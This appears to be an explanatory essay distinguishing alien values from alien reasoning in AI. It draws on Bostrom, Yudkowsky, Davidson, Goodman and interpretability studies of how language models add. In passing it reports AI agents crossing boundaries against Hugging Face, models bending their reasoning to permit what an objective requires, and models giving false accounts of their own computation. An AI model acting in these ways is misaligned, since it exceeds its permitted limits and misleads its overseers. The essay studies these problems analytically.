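# Alien Values and Alien Reasoning: Two Separate Claims About AI Minds

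## What people mean by an alien mind

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), an alien mind is a machine mind that differs deeply from human minds. Writers use the phrase in two senses and often conflate them. Some mean that an advanced AI would want things that no human wants, and others mean that it would think in ways foreign to people. A machine could fit either description without fitting the other. For example, a system that cared only about counting grains of sand might plan the count as a surveyor would, and a system that wanted to cure human diseases might find cures through reasoning that no doctor could follow.

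The phrase "alien mind" has a long history in science fiction, and people who build AI now use it too. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, urged that people keep control of the future in the face of "an alien intellect exceeding our own". The phrase alone does not settle whether such a warning is about an AI's values or its reasoning, and evidence that one is alien is not automatically evidence that the other is.

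### Values, reasoning, concepts and capability

An agent is anything that acts to bring something about. Its values, also called its final goals, are the things it wants for their own sake. An instrumental goal is something the agent wants because it helps achieve something else. If a woman saves money to visit her sister, saving is an instrumental goal, and her sister's company may well be a final one.

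Reasoning is how an agent forms beliefs from evidence, draws inferences and chooses actions to achieve its goals. It uses concepts, which are distinctions that a mind represents and uses to sort things, such as the one between a promise and a forecast. Concepts are part of reasoning, but they also limit values, because an agent with no concept of fairness cannot want fairness for its own sake.

An agent's capability is which tasks it can do and how well. An agent can be more capable than people without being strange, though the two are easy to confuse. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that bats interpret sonar better than people do, calculators beat people at arithmetic and chess programs beat them at chess. The bat's way of outdoing us looks foreign because it relies on a sense that most people do not use at all. The calculator's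 does not, because it does sums by a procedure close to the one children learn at school, only faster and without mistakes.

"Alien" here means outside the range found across the whole human species, not just unfamiliar to the speaker. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, writes in *Humans in Funny Suits* that the Americans in the 1960 film *Psycho* struck him as more alien than most aliens on television. Those Americans are not alien by this definition, however odd they look to a later viewer, but Yudkowsky's larger point fits it. He argues that an alien is alien because of its mind rather than its shape, so a creature of pure crystal that thinks like an English speaker of the late twentieth century is a human in a funny suit.

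The alien-values claim is that an AI's final goals would fall outside the range found among humans. The alien-reasoning claim is that the way it thinks would fall outside the human range, whatever its goals.

Alien values and alien reasoning are both matters of degree. An AI might share nearly all human goals but weigh them in proportions that no person would accept, or it might want something no human has ever thought of. It might draw familiar inferences with a few unfamiliar concepts, or share hardly any concepts with people. The claims also vary in strength. A writer may claim that an AI *could* be alien, that nobody is entitled to assume it isn't, or that the AI systems companies actually train *will* be alien. Writers switch between these claims without noting it, and an argument that establishes the first may do very little to support the last.

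### The two claims in print

Yudkowsky made both claims in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, which he wrote in June 2022. It is a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as broadly competent as a human, will kill everyone.

Item 21 supports the alien-values claim. Yudkowsky contrasts questions such as what the environment is really like, which have something close to a single answer, with the choice of a utility function, where "there are unbounded degrees of freedom". A utility function represents an agent's final goals mathematically by assigning each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent wants more. In his view, an agent could hold many different sets of goals stably, even after thinking them over. He argues that reality corrects bad beliefs but not bad goals. The item does not support the alien-reasoning claim and counts somewhat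 against it, because Yudkowsky expects training to push every mind toward the same few answers about how to learn about the world.

Item 33 is about thought, not goals. Yudkowsky writes that an AI does not think like you do and "doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use". His example is GPT-3, a language model (a program that learns to predict text) that OpenAI released in 2020. He separates two reasons for not knowing what such a model is thinking. The first is that the network is opaque, because it stores what it has learned as a vast array of numbers that people cannot read. The second is that the contents would very likely not translate into human thinking even if people could read them. A locked diary in plain English is opaque too, but its contents are human, so researchers' inability to fully read a network is no evidence that its thoughts are alien.

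Yudkowsky gives little argument for the second reason in the item itself. The nearest support is item 32, where he says that words are only the surface of human thought and that no dataset contains the parts underneath, so a system trained to imitate the words would not copy the thinking. If he is right, there is one less reason to expect language models to think like humans. Showing that whatever produces their words is foreign to us would still require evidence about what the networks contain.

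Items 21 and 33 may look inconsistent, but both can be true of one mind if its strangeness lies in its concepts. Such a mind could converge on the right way to learn about the world and still be utterly alien in its thinking, much as two mapmakers can follow the same rules of measurement and mark quite different features. The edited version of MIRI's *AGI Ruin* dated May 2025 keeps both items word for word, including the reference to GPT-3.

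Two other items on the list describe superior capability that can easily be mistaken for alien reasoning. In item 28, Yudkowsky observes that a powerful AI would search options that people never examine. In item 36, he imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century, who would study it and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the design exploits physical regularities unknown at the time. The example is a fair warning about what a smarter opponent could do. But the engineers who designed air conditioners thought as other humans do and knew more physics, so a plan that baffles everyone who reads it may come from greater knowledge alone.

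Pachocki bases his view on how developers make AI. He describes AI as grown more than designed. Developers repeat a simple optimization step an enormous number of times, and nobody can fully describe how the resulting system works overall, although researchers can pick out small mechanisms within it, much as neuroscientists do in a brain. Because AI comes from a fundamentally different process than human intelligence did, he concludes that "we cannot assume it adheres to human principles by default". He adds that we also cannot assume it generalizes from those principles as a human would.

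The first half of that conclusion concerns values. The machine might not care about human principles. The second half is closer to reasoning. Generalizing from a principle means deciding which new cases fall under it, and that depends on a mind's concepts and inferences. A machine could sincerely hold the principle "do no harm" and still classify actions as harmful or harmless in ways that no person would.

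Pachocki defines value alignment, the property he most wants in future systems, as the ability both to hold high-level principles and to generalize from them, so the term covers both values and reasoning. One of his examples is an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents did not manipulate people to gain access, but they crossed other boundaries that their training in other settings should have taught them. They may have valued staying within bounds but had an odd idea of where those bounds were, or they may have learned a single narrow prohibition and cared about nothing beyond it. Pachocki calls the episode a failure of generalization, which is consistent with both explanations.

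Pachocki's conclusion is the middle one in strength of the three above, since he denies that people may assume human principles but does not assert that machines lack them. Part of what he means by "alien" concerns capability. He calls the intelligence that comes from scaling up these systems "not directly comparable to human intelligence", because an AI can become very useful or very dangerous by surpassing people in enough respects while it lags in the rest. A system with such uneven skills could still have ordinary goals and think in ordinary ways. He also warns that a model trained hard on difficult objectives can learn to bend its well-meaning thoughts until they permit what the objective requires, a failure familiar in people as motivated reasoning.

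People who predict that AI will reason in alien ways don't always mean it as a warning. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, argued in an answer for Edge, an online forum for scientists and writers, that the most important thinking machines will be "those that think what we can't think". He expects that physicists will need minds unlike our own to solve quantum gravity, dark energy and dark matter, and that later questions may take hundreds of different kinds of mind. He also expects people to find the answers hard to accept. Kelly hopes these minds will work on questions that humans chose, which makes sense only if a mind can reason in alien ways without having alien goals.

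### Bostrom's separation of thinking from wanting

Philosophers had drawn much of this distinction years before OpenAI released GPT-3. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This definition doesn't specify the agent's goals, so an agent that predicts accurately and finds efficient plans counts as intelligent whether it uses them to advance medicine or to make paperclips.

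Bostrom bases his orthogonality thesis on this definition. The thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He pictures a graph of intelligence against final goals, where almost every point is a possible agent. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long if it can modify itself.

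To show how broad the definition is, Bostrom borrows a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit. This man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit argued that such a preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still predict and plan flawlessly, and so be highly intelligent in the sense that matters for forecasting what he will do. His one very odd value need not make his reasoning strange.

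The two claims require information about how an agent reasons, but the graph's intelligence axis measures only how well it reasons. Two equally skilled agents at the same point on the graph could use different concepts and methods of inference, so that any person could follow one agent's reasoning but not the other's. Bostrom's thesis therefore separates what an agent wants only from how capably it thinks. It implies that great intelligence does not guarantee human values, but leaves open whether that intelligence would be of a human kind.

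Bostrom also suggests that a very capable system might have a makeup so alien that nothing in it clearly plays the part that beliefs and desires play in people. To ask whether a system has strange goals or strange thinking, we have to be able to find both in it and tell them apart. That might be impossible with such a mind, which would make it an extreme case of alien reasoning.

### The space of possible minds

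One argument for expecting alien minds starts from the number of possible minds. In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008), Yudkowsky describes a map of all possible mind designs. Humans occupy a tiny dot on it, because members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ much in their complex machinery. Around the dot is a region of minds that are smarter than people but still recognizable as persons. Around that is a region of whatever those minds might grow into, and all other minds lie beyond it. Yudkowsky writes that any two AI designs might be less similar to each other than a person is to a petunia. People and petunias at least share ATP synthase, a molecular machine that has hardly changed in two billion years.

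Yudkowsky considers only minds whose makeup fits into a trillion bits of description. There are roughly 2 to the power of a trillion such descriptions, a number with about 300 billion digits. Each one is a chance for "all minds do X" to be false and for "at least one mind does X" to be true. He concludes that people should work out what a particular mind will do from how it is made, rather than declare that all minds do something or that no mind does.

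Bostrom uses a similar picture. He remarks that the political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but that their brains are nearly identical and they are close neighbors in the space of all possible minds. Writers on AI risk have often drawn a stronger conclusion from this picture, that an artificial mind will probably fall outside the human part of the space because that part is so small.

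The size of the space does not support that step. The probability that a training process produces a human-like mind is the sum of its probabilities of producing each human-like mind. That sum is guaranteed to equal the fraction of possible minds that are human-like only if the process is equally likely to produce every possible mind, and no training process is. For example, almost no strings of a thousand letters are English prose, but a typist at work produces English prose nearly every time. Machine learning offers a closer example. Among all the functions that fit a network's training examples, far more go wrong on new examples than get them right, yet trained networks often do well on new examples because training heavily favors some functions over others.

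Bostrom's paper illustrates how much the process that produces a mind matters. He argues that an intelligent extraterrestrial would probably have motives related to food, injury, predators and offspring, and that one from a social species might also resent free-riders and worry about its reputation. He can predict this much because knowing that the creature evolved greatly narrows the range of minds it could have. Bostrom then observes that an artificial mind need not care about any of these things, and that a machine's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay. That is hard to dispute as a claim about what is possible, but what a particular machine will want depends on what made it, just as it does for the extraterrestrial.

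The way language models are trained could make them both like and unlike people. In an interview that Simon Willison quoted in October 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that developers are building something more like ghosts than animals, because they train models to imitate what people have put on the internet instead of evolving them. He suggested that this starts from a different point in the space of intelligences. The following month, in *The space of minds*, Karpathy listed several differences between these systems and brains, including the physical material and the learning algorithm, and ranked the optimization pressure as the most important. The pressure to solve the problem and win the user's approval shapes language models much more than the pressure to survive in a tribe, which shaped animals.

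Because a model is trained to imitate human writing, there is reason to expect it to be more like people, at least in its behavior, than a mind picked at random from the space of possible minds. Rewarding it for solving problems is a reason to expect it to drift away from them. Pachocki describes the same tension in OpenAI's work, where some methods steer a model toward the well-behaved part of what it learned from human text, and further training on very hard objectives can undo the effect. His argument from origin is at least the right kind, because it concerns the process that produces the model. But the fact that this process differs from the one that made us isn't enough to determine how much the model will differ from us, or in what ways.

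The map also has no labeled axes, a defect that would remain even if every mind were equally likely. Two points can be far apart because the minds run on different hardware, have different senses, want different things or think with different concepts, and Yudkowsky's picture does not show which. Minds that are built differently may still want the same things and think with the same concepts, just as two programs that sort a list of names may share no code and return the same list. Bostrom treats the small size of the human dot as a reason for caution about an AI's motives. In *Humans in Funny Suits*, Yudkowsky applies the same lesson to emotions, humor and perception. He argues that people predict one another by simulating the other person's anger or fear in their own brains, and that this method fails for a mind with emotions no human has felt. It could fail because the mind wants other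 things or because it works in another way. Both writers may be right about their cases, but they need a separate reason for each, beyond the size of the space of possible minds.

### Four combinations

The two claims are logically independent, so there are four kinds of mind to consider. Real systems would fall at many points between these four.

A whole brain emulation, a computer model that copies one person's brain in fine detail, is the clearest candidate for a digital mind with both human values and human reasoning, though Bostrom cautions that the copying or later enhancement could corrupt its values. Yudkowsky, in item 24 of his list, describes an AI that wants exactly what people would want if they reflected more fully. He thinks developers have no hope of building it on their first try, but the example shows that human values need not come with human thought. Parfit's man shows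 the reverse, human thought without human values. Yudkowsky's example of a process alien in both respects is natural selection, which he calls a "Real Alien". It builds complex machines without emotions or foresight, and it favors whatever leaves more descendants. It doesn't want anything, so it belongs in the table only by analogy.

| | Human-like reasoning | Alien reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Human values** | A faithful emulation of a particular person's brain (Bostrom) | An AI that wants what people would want on reflection, and pursues it with concepts no person has (adapted from MIRI) |
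| **Alien values** | A man who plans as others do but is indifferent to his own pain on any future Tuesday (Parfit, in Bostrom) | Natural selection, treated as if it were an agent with descendants as its goal (*Humans in Funny Suits*) |

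## What could be alien about a way of thinking

Suppose a doctor and a machine study the same thousand chest X-rays. The machine could have different standards from the doctor and accept inferences that she would reject as invalid. It could share her standards but have different expectations, because it groups patients by different similarities and so predicts different things about the next one. It could reach the same diagnoses by a different procedure. Or it could have a different pattern of strengths and errors, being right about as often as she is but wrong about different patients. People describe all four as "thinking differently", but evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

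The neuroscientist David Marr's *Vision* (1982) helps to separate a reasoner's standards and expectations from its procedures. Marr argued that to understand any system that processes information, we have to know what it computes and why, which representations and steps it uses, and what physical machinery carries out the steps. A cash register and a shopkeeper with a pencil both compute the total of a list of prices, but they use different steps. Standards and expectations belong to what a reasoner computes, because they settle which conclusions it draws from which evidence. Procedures belong to how it computes them. Errors can come from either source. A doctor may miss a tumor because she did not expect one in so young a patient, or because she lost her place halfway through a checklist. An odd pattern of mistakes therefore shows that something about the reasoning differs, but not whether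 the difference is in what is computed or how.

### Beings who reject our logic

A mind that did not accept the laws of logic at all would have the most radically different standards. The German logician Gottlob Frege imagined such beings in 1893 to attack the view that logical laws are generalizations about how human minds happen to work. If that view were right, there could be creatures whose minds worked otherwise. His example is beings who deny that an object is identical with itself. *The Search for Logically Alien Thought* (Conant, 1991) reconstructs his argument.

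He then asks whether they or we are right. Anyone who tries to answer has admitted that there is a standard of correctness beyond either side's mental habits. But someone who refuses to answer can no longer claim that his own theory of logic is true, only that people built like him cannot help believing it.

Conant argues that someone who reports only that the aliens judge differently, without saying who is right, faces a dilemma. If the aliens' judgment conflicts with ours, the two cannot both be true, and to say so is already to apply logic to both. If the judgments merely differ, they disagree no more than the moos of two cows do, and nothing shows that the aliens are thinking. Frege said that in such beings we would have found "a hitherto unknown type of madness". Conant takes him to mean disturbed thought rather than a rival form of reason.

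Conant believes the argument leads further than Frege intended. If the words "beings who think against logic" describe nothing, then saying that no such beings can exist rules nothing out either. Descartes had tried to preserve the idea by claiming that God could have made contradictions true, and that people can know this without grasping it, as they can touch a mountain but cannot put their arms around it. Conant, following Wittgenstein, suspects that there is nothing here to know, only words that seem to make sense. If so, a forecast that AI will be thoroughly illogical has no clear content, and it gives little reason for either fear or reassurance.

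Smaller departures from our logic are easy to understand. Intuitionist mathematicians, who follow L. E. J. Brouwer, reject the law of excluded middle, the rule that either a statement or its negation must be true, so they don't accept some proofs that most mathematicians do. Each side can understand the other because they agree about most inferences and can identify exactly where they disagree. A machine might depart from common practice at a point where no human logician has, and people could understand it in the same way. It might also differ in standards that logic doesn't settle, such as how much evidence to require before believing something.

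### Whether we could recognize alien concepts

Frege's argument concerns only the laws of logic. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, made a related case about whole systems of concepts. Several writers had claimed that other cultures or periods sort experience into categories with no counterpart in ours. Davidson observed that they made this claim in ordinary English. For example, the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf wanted to show that English could not be matched with Hopi, a Native American language, but he used English to explain what Hopi sentences meant.

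Davidson identifies a scheme of concepts with a language, or with a group of languages that translate into one another. A completely alien scheme would then be a language with no significant part that we could translate. Davidson thinks nothing could show that this was a language, since anything that suggests we cannot interpret an activity also suggests that it is not speech. He also holds that the claim needs an argument, so he looks for a test of whether something is a language that does not depend on translation.

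Davidson considers two accounts of how a language could carry an alien way of thinking. In the first, the language organizes the world. But organizing a closet means arranging the things in it, and a language that organized the world would have to pick out many of the same things ours does, which would give a translator somewhere to start. In the second, the language, or a theory stated in it, fits experience. Davidson argues that a theory that fitted all possible evidence would just be true, so an alien scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable".

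He doubts that we understand truth well enough apart from translation to use this test. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski. A satisfactory account of truth for German, given in English, must imply statements such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", and the second half translates the German sentence.

Partial differences between ways of thinking are easier to understand. If a friend watches a ketch sail past and admires the handsome yawl, he may have mistaken one kind of two-masted boat for another, or he may use the word "yawl" differently from us. We can choose between these explanations only by assuming that he is right about most other things, such as where the masts are. Davidson concludes that to understand speakers we must take them to be right about most things, and that we could therefore never be in a position to judge that others had radically different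 concepts or beliefs. He does not infer that all speakers share one conceptual scheme, because if it makes no sense to say that schemes differ, it also makes no sense to say that they are the same.

His conclusion is about what we could judge. The best objection to it is that failing to translate a mind tells us something about our own abilities, and the mind may still exist. *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) examines a version of this objection that the philosopher Thomas Nagel made in 1986. People with a permanent mental age of nine will never grasp some truths that other adults can. Other beings might surpass those adults in the same way, and might have thoughts that no ordinary human could ever have.

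Edward replies that Nagel never addresses the appeal to Tarski, and that Davidson can allow for superior beings anyway. He describes a child who knows the rules of chess and sees a player resign. The players explain that one of them could have forced checkmate in four moves, and demonstrate it on the board. The child cannot follow, and tests show that the child will only ever be able to follow such explanations for simple positions. Yet the child has every concept in the explanation, including king and move. In the same way, a superior being's thoughts might all have translations into English that no human could understand.

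This defense of Davidson makes his argument less reassuring. A machine whose every thought translated into incomprehensible English would not have an alien scheme in his sense, but people would be no better able to check its reasoning than if it did. There can also be evidence of thought before anyone has translated anything. If a machine exchanged signals with its copies that nobody had interpreted, and it kept designing engines that worked, its success would be a good reason to think that it represented the world and drew conclusions from evidence. Davidson could answer that such a machine must deal with metal and heat as engineers do, so some translation ought to be possible. That seems right, but people would still have to study each machine to find out how much of its thought they share, because his argument cannot settle that beforehand.

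### A reasoner that expects something else

A reasoner could obey every law of logic, speak understandable English and still expect things that no person expects. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), using the invented color word *grue*. In a version with the date updated, a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before January 1, 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then.

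Suppose that people have so far examined a thousand emeralds and found them all green. Each was also grue, since it was green and someone examined it before 2030. One reasoner infers from these stones that all emeralds are green, and another infers that all emeralds are grue. Both have generalized from the examined emeralds to all emeralds. When a miner digs up a new emerald on January 1, 2030, the first reasoner predicts that it will be green, and the second predicts that it will be blue. The second reasoner does not expect any stone to change color, because it thinks that the emeralds already examined will stay green and that the unexamined ones are already blue.

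Goodman argued that "grue" can't be dismissed as a color word for having a date built into it, because which words have dates in them depends on the words one starts with. Let *bleen* mean blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2030, and bleen otherwise". For that speaker, "green" is the word with the date in it, and there is no logical reason to prefer either vocabulary.

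Probability theory locates the disagreement precisely. A prior is the probability that an agent assigns before it sees the evidence in question. According to Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses change with new evidence as follows:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if all emeralds are green ÷ probability of the evidence if all are grue)

Both hypotheses imply that every emerald examined before 2030 will be green, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and examining more emeralds before then doesn't change the odds. If the green reasoner starts at a million to one in favor of green and the grue reasoner at a million to one in favor of grue, neither will have changed their odds after ten thousand emeralds. They differ only in their priors. A green emerald in 2030 would refute the grue hypothesis, but the grue reasoner could then adopt another version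 of it dated 2031. Theorems on agreement between learners address whether enough evidence must eventually make such reasoners' beliefs converge.

The grue reasoner is easy to understand. A few sentences of English are enough to explain what it believes and why, and anyone who has read them can predict what it will say about the next stone. It is worrying because its predictions about stones examined before 2030 match everyone else's, so nobody could use them to identify it in time.

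The examples used to train a network can also fit more than one rule, just as the emeralds that people have already examined do. In a 2019 study, Geirhos and colleagues showed image-recognition networks pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People mostly went by shape and answered "cat", whereas the networks tended to go by texture and classify the picture as an elephant. Cats in ordinary photographs have both the shape and the fur of cats, so either rule fits the training examples, and the networks had learned the one that people mostly don't use.

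### How language models add

Davidson's interpreter begins with the sentences that a speaker holds true. Researchers studying an AI have evidence that the interpreter lacks, because they can record what happens inside a network as it works and change it to see the effect. Addition is a good test, because most adults can describe one human procedure for it. To add 36 and 59 on paper, we add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add it to the 3 and the 5 to get 9.

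*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. The researchers trained a more readable component to approximate parts of the network, substituted it for those parts, and followed the computation through this replacement model. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method in detail. They found two paths running in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer, at about 92. The other handles only the last digits, and has in effect memorized that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 makes a number ending in 5. The model answers 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

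When the researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which was not the method they had traced. Lindsey and colleagues say the methods differ because the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, while its own way of adding developed separately during training, and nothing made the two agree.

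People also give false accounts of their own reasoning. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers choosing among identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but said they chose it for its quality. The model's explanation is a good reason to distrust what models say about how they think, but a weak reason to call them alien.

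In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three smaller models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number partly as a position on a line and partly as positions on four dials, which complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. A line combined with one dial makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, so they call this representation a generalized helix. It describes a number *a* by nine quantities: *a* itself, and the cosine and sine of 2π*a*/*T* for each period *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

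On this account, a model adds two numbers by turning the dials. To add 36 and 59, it starts at 6 on the dial of ten and moves 9 steps, past the top and round to 5, so the answer ends in 5. On the dial of two, an even number plus an odd number is odd. On the dial of five, 36 is at 1 and 59 is at 4, and adding these positions leads back to 0, so the answer is a multiple of five. The dial of a hundred points to 95, and the line distinguishes 95 from 195. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name introduced in earlier work on much smaller networks.

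To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers interfered with the computation. They ran a model on one sum and then on a second sum with a different first number. During the second run, they replaced the model's internal state for that number with the helix fitted to the original number, and measured how much the model's raw score for the original answer rose. At the best point in the network, it rose by 7.21. Inserting the complete original state raised it by 8.34, and a fit using ordinary powers of the number, such as its square and cube, raised it by only 3.09. The nine quantities evidently capture most of what the model uses about a number when it adds.

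The account has gaps. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines two helices into one, though they suspect it uses the trigonometric identity cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*. The helix for the answer mattered less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. Some models read numbers one digit at a time, so they must need further steps. Other researchers think that language models do arithmetic with many rules of thumb rather than a single algorithm.

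The Clock algorithm is partly familiar. Anyone who works out that a six-hour flight leaving at nine lands at three has added numbers on a dial. Kantamneni and Tegmark also point out that ordinary decimal digits are a helix of the same general kind, with periods of 10, 100 and so on. The units digit, for example, is a number's position on a dial of ten. The model's method seems foreign because it turns several dials at once and never carries a digit.

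The comparison with people is also uneven, because it sets the internal workings of a network against a method that people carry out deliberately on paper. That method does not describe what neurons do when someone sees at once that 36 and 59 make 95. The two studies give good evidence that models do not add the way schools teach. But neither study compared the models' procedure with what happens in brains, which would be necessary to show that it falls outside the human range.

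### Learning chess from a machine

People can sometimes learn from a mind that developed its ideas independently of people. The program AlphaZero mastered chess by playing against itself, without human supervision. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched inside AlphaZero for chess ideas that human players might not have.

The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity and searched for directions that affected its choice of moves. They then discarded concepts that they could not teach to a weaker network and concepts that seemed to add nothing to what human games already contained. For each remaining concept, they picked out chess positions that illustrated it.

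Four top grandmasters tried to learn chess concepts from AlphaZero. They first solved a set of positions unaided, then studied positions with AlphaZero's preferred moves, and finally solved new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the final set than on the first. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may encode knowledge that people do not yet have but can learn.

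The study had only four players, and part of their gain may have come from practice with an unusual kind of puzzle. A more important limitation is that the researchers kept only concepts that another network could learn. This made it more likely that people could learn them too, so the result doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable. The players were also grandmasters, and an ordinary club player might be as lost in the same positions as the child in Edward's example.

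The grandmasters also learned what to play rather than how to compute as AlphaZero does. The program examines too many positions for each move for a person to copy its method by hand. In Marr's terms, people can adopt part of what an alien reasoner computes without adopting its procedure. That is often enough, since a player who can see why a quiet pawn move is strong does not need to know how the machine found it.

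### Different mistakes

Two reasoners with the same score can make very different errors. If each gets ninety out of a hundred questions right, they may miss the same ten or miss twenty different ones between them. To find out whether a machine's errors are humanlike, we have to compare its answers with people's question by question.

On that test, some models look quite human. The three that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied got 77.2, 80.5 and 98.0 percent of their sums right, and all of them had more trouble with large numbers, as people do when they do sums in their heads.

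De Varda and colleagues found a similar likeness in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025). Reasoning models are language models that write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers gave people and models the same problems from seven kinds of task, including arithmetic and logic, and compared how long people took with how much text the models wrote. Models tended to write more on the problems that took people longer, and also on the kinds of task that took people longer. This is evidence that the same problems are hard for people and models, but it does not show that they take the same steps, because a problem that needs more steps under one method may well need more under another.

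Other mistakes look much less human. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) starts from an assumption behind most exams, that a few questions can test a student's grasp of an idea because students misunderstand ideas in a limited number of familiar ways. A model that misunderstands in other ways can pass the exam without the understanding that a pass would show in a person. In one case, a model correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme. Asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that did not rhyme, and when asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered no. Across concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, models that could define an idea often failed to apply it.

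Students also recite definitions they cannot use, so that part of the failure is familiar. It is much harder to imagine a person who, without any lapse of attention, can state a rule, breaks it in a simple case and immediately sees that the result breaks it. But the models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may have lost this weakness or acquired others. Even when a pattern of errors is strong evidence about the system tested, it is weak evidence about machine minds in general.

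### Which differences are conceivable, observed and intelligible

| What differs | Conceivable | Observed in AI systems | Whether people can follow the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards of inference | Yes for single rules; rejecting all logic has no clear meaning | No clear case | Yes, as long as most inferences are shared |
| Expectations | Yes, as grue shows | Yes, in image networks that go by texture | Yes, once someone has stated the rule |
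| Procedures | Yes | Yes compared with school methods; not established compared with brains | In part for addition |
| Strengths and errors | Yes | Yes, alongside many human-like errors | Sometimes; people can record a pattern of errors without knowing its cause |

The claim that AI reasoning could be alien is easiest to defend in its modest form. Some machines already generalize by unexpected rules or fail in unexpected places, and people have been able to describe what they do, but nobody has managed to describe a mind that rejects reason altogether.

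People may be able to describe a mind's reasoning in principle but still be unable to follow it in time to act. People worked out how a few models add numbers below a hundred, but they had full access to the networks and no time limit. A machine that reasons by ordinary standards could produce an argument a million steps long, with each step valid and stated in familiar terms, and no one could check it unaided.

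## Why behavior alone cannot separate strange goals from strange reasoning

Suppose a program that manages a shop's stock orders four thousand umbrellas in a month with no rain in the forecast. Its goal may be to fill the storeroom with umbrellas, which no shopkeeper would want, and the order is an efficient way to do that. Or its goal may be ordinary profit, and it arrived at the order through a calculation that no shopkeeper would make. The order would be the same in either case, so it can't show which explanation is right.

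Watching the program for longer may not show whether its goals or its reasoning are strange. People usually succeed in inferring one another's goals and reasoning from behavior, but they rely on assumptions about how the two normally fit together. Those assumptions are in doubt when the mind may be alien.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields that use mathematics to infer goals from behavior. Economists estimate people's preferences from their choices. In inverse reinforcement learning, engineers infer a goal from demonstrations so that a machine can pursue it. Researchers in both fields usually assume that people maximize their expected reward, and they find that different rewards can explain the same choices.

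A forecaster can predict behavior under familiar conditions by extrapolating from past behavior, without asking about goals. This can fail when conditions change, as in an example from Rawat and Rust. Denmark has taxed new cars heavily for so long, and with so little variation, that past sales could not show how buyers would respond to a much lower tax. Economists had to estimate what buyers wanted and use that to predict their response. Predicting what an AI would do with powers it has never had poses a similar problem.

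### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent using a policy, a reward function and a planner. The policy, π, gives the agent's action in every situation. The reward function, *R*, represents the agent's goals by assigning each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1, with higher numbers for what the agent wants more. The planner, *p*, contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. It turns a reward function into a policy, so *p*(*R*) = π.

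The observer sees the behavior π and has to infer both the reasoning *p* and the goal *R* from it. Different pairs of *p* and *R* can produce the same π, just as 3 and 4, 2 and 6, and −3 and −4 all multiply to 12.

Suppose the stock program can order only umbrellas or sunglasses, and it orders umbrellas. At least three descriptions fit this choice.

| Planner | Reward for umbrellas | Reward for sunglasses | Action |
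|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Umbrellas |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Umbrellas |
| Indifferent: orders umbrellas whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Umbrellas |

The anti-rational program has the goal of avoiding umbrellas but always chooses the worst action for that goal, so it orders them. The indifferent program has no goals, and it would still order umbrellas if we assigned it any other rewards.

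Armstrong and Mindermann prove the general version. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is trivial, as they say, because a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns the observed policy is enough. The result holds even if the observer already knows the entire policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise, so further observation cannot help.

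An assistant that tried to serve such an agent could go badly wrong. Its regret is the gap between the best result it could have achieved for the agent and the result it achieved. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, its regret would be at least half of the largest possible under some reward function consistent with everything it has seen.

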